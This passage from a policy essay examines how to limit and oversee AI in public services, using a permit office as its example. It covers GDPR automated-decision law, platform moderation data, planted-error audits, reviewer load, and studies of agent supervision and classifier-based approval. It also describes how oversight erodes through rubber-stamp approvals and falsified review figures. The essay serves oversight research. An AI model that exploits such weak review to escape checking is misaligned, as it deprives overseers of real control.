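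To calculate the leakage, we would need ΔQ, which depends on how fast deposits would have grown without the corset, and the Bank of England thought that impossible to know. The bills were such close substitutes for deposits that b was probably near a, and ΔS is roughly the growth in bills plus whatever went unrecorded. The Bank also defended leaving the bills outside the control. Analysts could see them and add them back to the published total. If the authorities had closed that route, companies might have lent to one another directly, and nobody could have counted those loans.

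When the corset ended in June 1980, business returned to the banks. In the month to mid-July, the interest-bearing deposits it had restrained rose by about 14 per cent. Sterling M3, the version of M3 for which the government had published targets since 1976, rose by over 5 per cent in that month and over 7 per cent in three months. Private deposits grew by £3,000 million in July while the bills fell by £1,000 million, so business returning from the bills explains at most about a third of the rise. The rest was some mixture of real growth and business that had been hidden elsewhere, and officials struggled to tell the two apart just when they had to decide whether monetary policy was too loose.

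The Chancellor said in 1981 that all the corset had achieved was "to make the published figures artificially low" (Hansard). The Bank's review is more favourable, crediting the scheme with containing wholesale deposits and the borrowing and redepositing that had inflated M3. Goodhart's view, in a memo of November 1973, was closer to the Chancellor's. He predicted that most of the business would move to other channels and that the effect would be mainly cosmetic, and he described the apparent aim as presentational. The corset is therefore imperfect evidence about limits in general, because its designer never expected it to change much beyond the figures. The Bank's more general conclusion is harder to dismiss. It suspected that people could develop close substitutes for money however it was defined, and thought a temporary control more likely to have a real effect because new channels take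 time to build.

### What economists ask of an intermediate target

A money total is an intermediate target, something a central bank steers because it cannot steer inflation directly. The textbook requirements, given in the lecture notes *Monetary Goals & Targets*, are that it be measurable, controllable and important to the final goal. Davis (1990), in *Intermediate Targets and Indicators for Monetary Policy*, defines the last requirement more exactly as a reasonably close, predictable relation to the goal. The total of deposits restrained by the corset did well on measurement and control, but it was a poor predictor even of sterling M3, which tended to grow faster than those deposits while the corset was on and more slowly while it was off.

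Controllability is worth adding to the three tests for a limit on AI, since none of them matches it exactly. The permit board can refuse a contract, but it cannot stop a supplier from building AI into software that the offices already use. A quantity that is very easy to control is also suspect, because banks could hold down their deposits partly by moving the business elsewhere.

Davis reports the objection that steering by an intermediate target gives poorer results than aiming at the goal itself, and he finds its logic impeccable. He still sees a case for intermediate targets, because too many other things affect the final outcome to judge a central bank fairly by it. Similarly, a permit board can be held responsible for how many offices depend on one tool, but not for whether the supplier has a bad year. Davis also distinguishes targets from indicators, which officials watch without trying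 to hit a particular value. A good indicator may become less reliable once it is made a target, so a board that caps one quantity should also watch another that carries no reward or penalty.

Svensson (1996) argues in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* that the ideal intermediate target is the central bank's own forecast of inflation. By definition, no current variable is more closely correlated with the goal. The bank can also publish the forecast and control it more easily than inflation itself. A permit service could likewise forecast how many applications it would process in a month without the AI tool next year. But Svensson's proposal requires a model of how policy affects the outcome, and a board that writes its own forecast can skew it.

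### Where the analogy with AI fails

When the corset began, money was measured in pounds and banks already reported their balance sheets in a common form. AI use has no such unit, and two offices with the same licence may use it very differently. Central banks also had years of data on money and prices. With AI, a supplier can replace the model behind a permit tool overnight, which changes the harm per case, a, while Q stays the same.

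Inflation figures are published regularly, so officials could see when money and prices stopped moving together. Nobody publishes an index of lost skill or lost influence, so a limit on AI could fail for years while the reported figure looked fine. Deposits also returned to the banks within weeks after the corset ended, whereas clerks may never regain their lost skills.

Staff in a public service may work around a cap on AI less than banks worked around the corset. A bank lost profit on every loan it turned away, but a permit manager's salary seldom depends on how many drafts the tool writes. Companies whose competitors are adopting the same tools have much the same incentive to work around a cap as the banks did.

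## The share of decisions delegated to AI

If the permit board asked its twenty managers what share of their decisions they had delegated to AI, most would probably say none, because a clerk signs every permit. A signed decision still counts as delegated if the tool settled the case, so a regulator needs a way to tell when it did. Data protection lawyers have worked on this problem for years, because European law gives people special rights when no human makes the decision about them.

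### From "solely automated" to "no meaningful human involvement"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to exempt managers who always involve a clerk at some point in the process.

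In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court had found, however, that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The EU judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid the rules by calling its score mere preparation, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

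Under the ruling, a regulator can count how often the outcome follows the AI system's output. If clerks refuse 97 of every 100 applications that the permit tool recommends refusing, the tool is arguably making the refusals. But the number is ambiguous, because clerks who read every file carefully would also refuse 97 if the tool was right 97 times. The ruling also makes it harder to count decisions, because when an agency sends one score to three banks and all three refuse, a statistician could record one automated decision or three.

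Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since reworded the test. Under its section on automated decisions, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister may make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. If Britain capped the share of solely automated decisions, such regulations could bring it under the cap without any office changing how it works.

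The same Act uses a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An approval button that people press without thinking would pass this test, but it should fail the general test. According to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for public bodies in London, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must be competent and act in time.

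Even the general test leaves out many decisions. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that draft British guidance on the test covers "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. This matters more for a count of delegated decisions than for individual rights, which other laws may protect, because the count would miss every case where a person plays a small but real part. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, argued that many risks of discrimination are much the same whether a decision is fully or only partly automated.

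British figures show that the measured share of automated decisions depends on what is counted as automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reported in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. It noted that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead, and inferred that true automation is low because people remain involved. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* casts doubt on that inference. It found that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many of them had believed that a human was in the loop, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. In finance, the ICO's figures put automated decision-making in 55 per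 cent of AI applications, but only 2 per cent of those, or about 1 per cent of all AI applications in the sector, are fully autonomous.

These numbers may soon rise because employers are reporting their automation more accurately. Employers who have been overstating their human review can now either admit that they automate and add the legal safeguards, or give a person a genuine role in every candidate's case. Involving a person in every case is often impractical with large numbers of applicants, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), so many employers will need to admit that they automate. Reported automation would then jump even though hiring practices hadn't changed, much as NASA's count of AI uses jumped when its reporting rules changed.

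### Eight social networks and one label

Content moderation provides the best natural test of whether anyone can measure the share. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law, online platforms must file a record in a public database each time they restrict a user's content or account. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023. Each record has a field for whether automated tools found the content and another for how far the decision was automated (not at all, partially or fully). Few regulators will have better conditions for measurement, because the law requires the records, all platforms use the same form, the companies already log what they do, and there was no cap to give them a reason to distort the figures.

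Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, audited all 353 million records that eight large social networks filed in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. They compared the networks with one another, and each network's records with the transparency report that the same law requires it to publish. The records and reports often disagreed about automation.

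| Platform | In its transparency report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic (advertising excluded) | 95% automatic |
| X | 74.3% of account actions and 36.5% of content actions automated | No automation at all |
| Facebook | 93.9% of removals automatic | None fully automated, nearly all partially |
| Instagram | 98.4% of removals automatic | None fully automated, nearly all partially |

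Timing may explain part of TikTok's gap, because its report covered only September 2023 and overlapped with the database by less than a week. It can't explain X's gap, because X's report ran until 20 October, nearly four weeks after the database opened. That report described machine-learning models that sometimes act without a human reviewer. X also reported about 2.05 million actions in 54 days but filed only 466,400 records in 100 days. According to those records, X acted on every item on the day it appeared and never used automation, which Trujillo and colleagues call very implausible.

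Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, seems to have read the label differently. In the database's documentation, "fully automated" means that no human intervened in the entire "decision-process", a term it does not define. Meta's staff check samples of the system's work for accuracy, and the company may have counted that as intervention. Trujillo and colleagues would instead call a decision fully automated if no person reviewed that particular post or account, whatever people did to build or audit the system.

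Facebook and Instagram filed 87 million of the eight networks' 353 million records, so counting their partially automated decisions as fully automated would raise the networks' fully automated share by about 24 percentage points. Correcting X's records, which contain the most blatant contradiction, would hardly change the share, because X filed only about one record in 760. Across the whole database, Google Shopping filed more than two thirds of the records in those 100 days. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million records from all sixteen reporting platforms over ten days in November 2023, and found that Google Shopping was among the platforms that labelled most or all of their decisions fully automated. A European "share of moderation decisions made by AI" would therefore mainly reflect how Google Shopping moderates its listings.

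Later data did not settle the matter. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's first four transparency reports with each other, with the database as it stood in July 2025, and with the company's risk assessment and outside audit. Instagram's second report gave 15.4 million terminated accounts, while the database had 9.0 million. For the third report, the figures were 18.0 and 12.6 million. For the fourth, the database had the higher figure, with 23.7 million against 18.5 million in the report. The reports refer to "terminations" and the database to "restrictions", and the auditor, Ernst & Young, noted that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two. A regulator who can't establish the total number of decisions can't calculate what share of them was delegated to AI.

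Sekwenz and colleagues also reproduce Instagram's removal figures, from which the automated share follows.

| Instagram report | Content removals | Automated | Not automated | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.3 million | 75.1 million | 1.2 million | 98.4% |
| Second | 37.0 million | 35.7 million | 1.3 million | 96.5% |
| Third | 12.1 million | 10.5 million | 1.6 million | 86.8% |
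| Fourth | 6.8 million | 5.8 million | 1.0 million | 85.8% |

The automated share in the last column fell because Instagram's automated removals dropped by more than 90 per cent between the first and fourth reports, for reasons the reports do not give. People also made fewer removals, so the lower share does not show that Instagram brought people back into moderation. The share also depends on whether spam is counted. Instagram's second report included 29.6 million spam removals, nearly all automated, and without them the automated share for that period drops from 96 to 82 per cent.

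### A five-second approval

Trujillo and colleagues' proposed rule would settle the argument with Meta, but it would not address cases where a person looks at each item for only five seconds.

Suppose an authority makes 100,000 decisions a year, 80,000 of them with no human involvement, and must meet a 30 per cent cap on that share. It routes 50,000 of the automated decisions past a clerk, who clicks "approve" on each after five seconds. The authority can now report 30 per cent, and the approvals take 69 hours a year. If a careful check took ten minutes, checking them all carefully would take more than 8,300 hours. With a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be worth more than 165,000 hours of work, or roughly a century of one clerk's time, to outweigh the time saved by cheating.

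This can happen without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes an earlier study's warning that people "rubber stamp" decisions an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. According to Kingsley Napley, the ICO counts a decision as automated if the human cannot genuinely influence it. The authority's decisions would count as automated under that test, but the regulator would first have to prove that the 50,000 approvals involved no genuine human influence.

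A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have in effect delegated their decisions to AI. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites a 93 per cent approval rate for permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Users may be approving nearly everything without checking it, or 93 per cent of the requests may have been harmless, in which case a perfect reviewer would have approved just as many.

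Planted errors separate the two explanations, and they also yield a better estimate of the share:

D = U + R(1 − c)

The share of decisions delegated in practice is D = U + R(1 − c), where U is the share that no person sees, R is the share that a person approves, and c is the proportion of planted errors that the approvers catch. Decisions that people make themselves are not counted as delegated. In the example, U is 30 per cent and R is 50 per cent. If the clerks catch one planted error in ten, D is 30 + 50 × 0.9, or 75 per cent. If they catch eight in ten, D is 40 per cent. With 200 planted errors and a catch rate of one in ten, chance would move c by about four percentage points either way and D by about two, which is accurate enough for a cap.

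The formula treats an approval as human to the extent that the person would have stopped a wrong answer. Tests with planted errors still overrepresent mistakes that are easy to stage, and they fail if clerks can recognise the planted cases. But an authority can no longer lower D, the delegated share, by having clerks approve answers with a five-second click. It can do so only by improving its checking or by having people decide more cases themselves.

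### Experienced users interrupt more

The share of decisions delegated to AI could fail to track harm even if everyone measured it honestly. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies how people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. Users of Claude Code can approve each action or let the agent run without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent.

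Measured as a delegated share, experienced users handed over twice as much as beginners, and a cap of 30 per cent would have flagged them. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the cap would most restrict the users who were monitoring the agent most actively.

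The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Anthropic notes that the product asks for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting to suit a preference they already had. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. Not every interruption is a check, either. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent they had enough help to carry on alone. Even the experienced users left about 91 per cent of steps uninterrupted, and neither rate measures how many harmful actions got through.

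A more troubling result of the study for a regulator is that human oversight was less common on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for software developers, 87 per cent had some form of human oversight on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent did on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An average over all actions would hide this difference. The agent made up for some of it by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

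Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, since this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells the agent and would bear the cost of such a rule, but the calculation for approvals that take five seconds each supports its argument.

Permit offices may not follow the same pattern. A programmer soon notices when a program breaks, and can usually undo the change. A clerk who lets the tool issue refusals hears about a mistaken one only if the applicant appeals, so with experience the clerk may come to trust the tool without learning when to step in. Software development accounts for nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured, and there is far less evidence about work like the clerk's.

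### When people make more mistakes

A cap on the share also rests on the assumption that people make better decisions than the AI. Suppose the permit tool gets 2 per cent of applications wrong and clerks working unaided get 5 per cent wrong. Cutting the tool's share of 10,000 annual applications from 80 to 30 per cent moves 5,000 cases to the clerks and adds 150 errors a year. If the error rates were reversed, the same cap would prevent 150 errors a year. A board that knows only the share therefore cannot tell whether its cap reduces errors.

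Published accuracy figures seldom help either. Sekwenz and colleagues note that Instagram reports overturning 8.4 per cent of automated decisions, while TikTok reports an error rate of 1.4 per cent, and that the two figures can't be compared because there is no common definition. Without matching figures for human moderators, readers can't tell from either number whether people would have done better.

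*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that withhold a prediction when it is too uncertain and leave the case to a person. This design assumes that unaided human judgement is better in such cases, which the paper calls "frequently unwarranted". A loan officer, for example, is no better able than the model to predict whether an applicant will repay in three years. The paper does not claim that automated decisions are better in general. It also cites a large body of research in which people follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. An authority that adds weak review may therefore keep the model's errors and also have to pay reviewers.

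Sargeant and colleagues identify a legal problem that a cap could easily cause. An office that must send more cases to people will be tempted to send those with the least certain predictions. These tend to involve groups for which the model had little data, so applicants from those groups would wait longer and depend more on which officer they happened to get. The researchers think this could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a warning flag on the uncertain ones, though they leave open whether the flag improves decisions.

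If the board fears mistakes, the argument from accuracy is decisive, and the board should limit uncaught errors directly rather than cap the share of decisions delegated to the tool. Accuracy matters much less if the board fears that clerks will forget how to decide, or that nobody in the service will be able to change course. A more accurate tool could bring on both losses faster, because people have less reason to practise or to object. The share is a reasonable early sign of these losses, as long as it counts the decisions the tool settles in practice. A single system also repeats its mistakes. If it misreads one kind of land certificate, it can turn away everyone who holds one, whereas clerks' errors are more likely to be scattered.

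### Refusals and permissions

The share of all decisions therefore makes a poor cap, but two narrower quantities work better. One is the number of high-stakes decisions that no person has genuinely examined. The legal test in Article 22, which covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, suggests where to draw the line. For the permit service, these would include refusals, revocations and applications to store chemicals near housing. The automated share of high-stakes decisions can differ greatly from the overall share. In Instagram's third report, automated systems made 87 per cent of all removals but only 4 per cent of removals for child nudity and physical abuse. Nearly half of the automated removals were spam, so moving spam alone to human moderators would have cut the overall share from 87 to 45 per cent.

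Limiting the number of such decisions is better than limiting their share, because an office can lower the share by adding trivial cases. An approval would count as examination only to the extent that the approvers catch planted errors, as in the formula for D. An office would most likely evade the limit by returning applications as incomplete until people give up, without recording a refusal. The count should therefore cover every application that ended without a permit.

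The other quantity is the list of actions that an AI system may take without approval. Software companies already use such lists. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a coding agent that may run many commands freely because they are on an approved list or run in a sealed-off environment. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks most of the rest. It blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and about 7 per cent of chats in this mode include at least one interruption of the user. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how often the agent interrupts people rather than how much harm it avoids. Because the classifier determines which actions a person sees, a regulator should count any action it allows as taken without approval.

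A permit service could let its tool acknowledge applications, ask for missing documents and renew permits where nothing has changed, and require a person's approval for everything else. Such a list takes little work to check, because anyone can read it and the tool's logs will show whether the tool did anything not on it. The board can vote on each new entry before it takes effect, which avoids the five-month delay of a quarterly count. Managers will try to get round the list with broad wording, so the board should reject entries such as "routine cases". The length of the list doesn't show how much the tool does, since renewals alone might make up half the service's work. The board would also need the yearly number of cases for each entry, and would have to keep planting errors among the decisions that still require a clerk's approval.

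## Human capacity to check AI decisions

Requiring a clerk to approve every refusal protects applicants only while the clerk has time to read the file. If the permit service has its AI tool draft more each year without adding reviewers, careful review will gradually give way to approvals that take a few seconds, even though the rule hasn't changed. One proposal is therefore to let AI use grow only as fast as people's capacity to check it. A board that adopted this proposal could allow AI to do any share of the drafting, as long as reviewers had time to check it.

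### Capacity, demand and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in the context of AI companies, whose own researchers now hand much of their coding to AI. In its terms, people have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it consists of expertise, staff time and tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight people actually achieve.

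That subtraction leaves out capacity because an organisation can have enough staff to check and still not check, whether to save money or through neglect. Suppose a week's drafts need 67 hours of checking and the permit service has 75 reviewer hours. If the manager puts the reviewers on the telephones for most of the week and they check for only 20 hours, there is a gap of 47 hours even though capacity exceeds demand, and a limit based only on capacity would miss it.

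AI can narrow or widen the gap. Automating routine work gives staff more time to check AI decisions, though they may use it to produce more instead. AI systems keep logs that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But AI also produces more output to check, employers may keep fewer staff, and those who remain can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues track changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, because organisations disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost. A board that wants to set a limit needs the absolute level, so it has to decide for itself what counts as a careful check.

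### Four records worth keeping

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, four of which suit a permit office as well as a laboratory. One of the four is staff time. Software would classify what is on each researcher's screen and report the proportion of hours spent on activities such as reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible, but employees' privacy is an obstacle. Hours are also a weak guide to quality, and the software cannot record thinking done away from the desk.

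A count of defects that escape review comes closest to measuring the gap. An organisation would sample AI outputs and record how a person reviewed each one, what defects anyone found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review or later. This takes more effort than the other three measures. People disagree about what counts as a defect in a complicated document, many outputs are part human and part AI, and the count includes only defects that some later check uncovers. In a permit service, this would skew the count towards wrongful refusals, because applicants appeal against those but seldom against permits they should not have received.

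Staff would complete a short survey each time they made a high-stakes decision. They would report whether AI supplied the options, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant change, and what oversight they exercised. The questions can go on an existing sign-off form, but Chan and colleagues judge feasibility to be only low to moderate because someone must first define which decisions are high-stakes and how to assess AI's role in them. Staff may also understate that role to protect their reputations.

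The last section treated a permission list as a limit. The list also helps to estimate how much human oversight is needed, because more may be necessary if AI can take significant actions without review.

The four records are most useful together. An increase in the use of AI in high-stakes decisions may be harmless, and a rise in recorded defects may only mean that people are checking more carefully. If both rise at once, the board has much more reason for concern.

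### Review load

None of these records has an obvious level at which a board should act. A ratio of work to time does:

Review load = cases × minutes per careful check ÷ available reviewer minutes

Suppose 200 applications arrive each week, the tool drafts a decision on every one, and a careful check takes 20 minutes. Checking them all takes 4,000 minutes a week. Three reviewers with 25 hours each for checking have 4,500 minutes, so the load is 4,000 ÷ 4,500, or 0.89. If applications increase, the reviewers can let a queue build up or shorten their checks.

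| Applications a week | Review load | Queue, if checks stay at 20 minutes | Length of check, if there is no queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.89 | No lasting growth | 20 minutes |
| 250 | 1.11 | Grows by 25 a week | 18 minutes |
| 300 | 1.33 | Grows by 75 a week | 15 minutes |
| 450 | 2.00 | Grows by 225 a week | 10 minutes |

If 300 applications arrive each week, 3,750 cases will be waiting after a year of 50 working weeks, which is nearly 17 weeks' work. Reviewers will then be tempted to shorten their checks, because applicants complain about delay but cannot see how long anyone spent on their file.

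Delays build up before the load reaches 1 because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its check is the average check time divided by (1 − load). If checks average 20 minutes, this is 40 minutes at a load of 0.5, 100 minutes at 0.8, 400 minutes at 0.95 and more than 33 working hours at 0.99. Three reviewers who share a queue have shorter delays, but these also rise steeply as the load nears 1. A board would therefore want to act when the load reaches perhaps 0.8 or 0.85.

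Using the tool less would not relieve an overloaded service, because deciding an application by hand takes a clerk 40 minutes, twice as long as checking a draft. Deciding 250 applications a week by hand would take 10,000 minutes, but the reviewers have only 4,500. The limit has to apply earlier, when the service decides how many clerks to keep after adopting the tool. It can also apply to new AI work, such as automatic yearly checks of existing permits, which the board can postpone without delaying any applicant.

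### Limiting the inflow

An institution may have to control the inflow of work when outsiders decide how much arrives. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for bodies such as patent offices and academic journals, where anyone may submit work and AI has made submissions easy to write. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

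In Naito's model, review work grows by a percentage each year, while hiring adds roughly the same number of people each year. If review work starts at half of what staff can handle and grows by 30 per cent a year, it exceeds their capacity after 2.6 years. Adding staff equal to a tenth of the original number each year extends this to 3.9 years. Halving the growth of work to 15 per cent, without hiring anyone, extends it to five years.

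The remedy begins with a cap on the total time that reviewers spend, for example 100 hours a week. They take cases in order, give each one the full check and carry over whatever they do not finish. Nobody has to rush, but the queue keeps growing if more work arrives than reviewers can finish within the cap. The institution would therefore also limit how many submissions each verified person may make. Anyone who exceeded the limit, or sent in something unusually heavy as measured by features such as the number of claims and pages, would have to spend extra time. Naito illustrates this with hours of waiting in person at an office, but does not recommend it as it stands, because it would most burden people such as disabled applicants and those in remote regions.

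In a simulation, the full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The inputs are assumed ranges rather than measurements, and most of the advantage disappears if applicants learn within about six years to write submissions that score as light. The limit on submissions per person is more robust. Even with the full design, half of all demand exceeds capacity by year ten in the median run.

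A permit service could perhaps limit how many applications one developer files in a month, but it can hardly refuse to decide applications that people have a legal right to make. A cap on reviewers' hours is easier to adopt, and if more applications arrive than reviewers can check in those hours, a queue will form that people will notice.

### Why overload goes unnoticed

Without such a cap, overload may go unnoticed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets through. Reviewers come to trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view (automation bias). Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the output.

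The service's own figures can hide the decline because, as Naito points out, an institution sees only the errors it detects. Suppose 10,000 cases contain 200 errors and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, correcting 120 and missing 80. The next year, 15,000 cases contain 300 errors, and the hurried reviewers catch 40 per cent, again correcting 120 but missing 180. The annual report gives the same number of corrected errors in both years.

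Patent examination provides evidence that people review work less well when they have less time. According to research that Naito cites, when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A more accurate AI system would not fully solve the problem, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors.

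Laws that require human oversight can add to the false assurance. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and to be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito objects that such mandates specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity is supposed to keep up with growing volume. An overloaded office can keep approving cases and reporting its throughput, and it will appear to outsiders to be working. When an error is found, the blame may fall on a reviewer who had no real control over the outcome.

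Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If reviewers exceed it, the organisation must slow the AI agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. They also recommend tracking how long cases have been waiting, approvals per hour, time per case, and how often reviewers overrule the system. If time per case fell suddenly, the permit board would know that checks were getting shorter, even if the queue stayed empty.

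### How much review a system needs

If only some cases need a check, the number of cases in the formula depends on the AI system. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level with its answer. Answers above a confidence threshold would stand, and a clinician would review the rest. The researchers chose the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

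Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5. To ensure that at least 76 per cent of final answers were right, with a statistical margin for chance, people would have to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably. For 10,000 cases, at 20 minutes per review, the difference is 320 hours. A supplier that swaps one model for another could therefore raise a service's review load by about a third with almost no change in accuracy.

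The exact difference is less certain than it looks. Systems tend to repeat the same few confidence figures, so the threshold can move only in steps. Both arrangements overshot the target, with an estimated 82.8 per cent of answers right for GPT-5.4 and 85.6 per cent for Sonnet 5.

A greater weakness is that no clinician reviewed any of the referred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of them right, so no arrangement in the study could do better than 90 per cent overall. To meet the target, reviewers would have to get at least 80.5 per cent right with GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent with Sonnet 5. At 60 per cent, the estimates would drop to about 71 and 77 per cent, and neither arrangement would pass the statistical test.

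### Confident reviewers

An experiment with programmers shows how far reviewers can fall short of such assumptions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. One program, for example, kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions had warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

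Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

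Activity is poor evidence of oversight. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, against 43 per cent for those who missed it, so software that measures work by typing could classify the most careful reviewers as idle. Successful tasks also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Part of that time was spent repairing the defect, so the figures do not show that longer checks would have caught twice as many defects.

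Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. A service that replaces experienced clerks with new ones could catch fewer errors even if its review load stayed constant.

These were short tasks with little at stake, and the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The 39 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what permit clerks would catch, so the service has to measure that itself.

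### Planting known errors

Review load is easy to calculate and almost as easy to falsify. With 250 applications a week, the permit service's true load is 1.11. If managers declare that 12 minutes is enough for a careful check, they can report 0.67. If they also list two colleagues who never open a file as reviewers for 25 hours a week each, they can report 0.4. They could lower the reported load further by classifying cases as too simple to need a check.

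The remedy is to plant errors, as in the last section's estimate of the delegated share. Invented reviewers will catch none of them, and rushed reviewers will catch fewer than careful ones. Someone outside the office should choose the errors and make sure none reaches an applicant.

The same method can show how long a careful check takes. The board could give reviewers sets of drafts with planted errors and allow 10, 15, 20 or 30 minutes for each. If they catch 45, 60, 72 and 74 per cent of the errors respectively, a careful check takes about 20 minutes, since the next 10 minutes add little, and managers don't have to supply the figure themselves. Naito suggests finding the maximum workload in a similar way, by plotting errors against workload in the institution's own records and staying below the point where errors start to rise.

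To offset the bias towards mistakes that are easy to stage, the board could also replay past cases, as Reid and colleagues suggest. People with ample time and resources first establish the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise but the test less realistic. If 2 per cent of real drafts are wrong and headquarters plants enough errors to raise that to 15 per cent, reviewers will see mistakes so often that they stay unusually alert, and the test will overstate how many they normally catch. If headquarters plants only 100 errors a year among 10,000 drafts, conditions are realistic, but a measured catch rate of 70 per cent could be off by nine points either way. The test could then detect a fall to 50 per cent but not one to 65 per cent.

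Reviewers' alertness may also fade soon after a visible failure. In the programming experiment, participants who met a silent defect straight after a visible failure fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If alertness does fade that fast, an annual test week would measure reviewers at their best, and spreading the planted errors across the year would be better.

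### When AI does the checking

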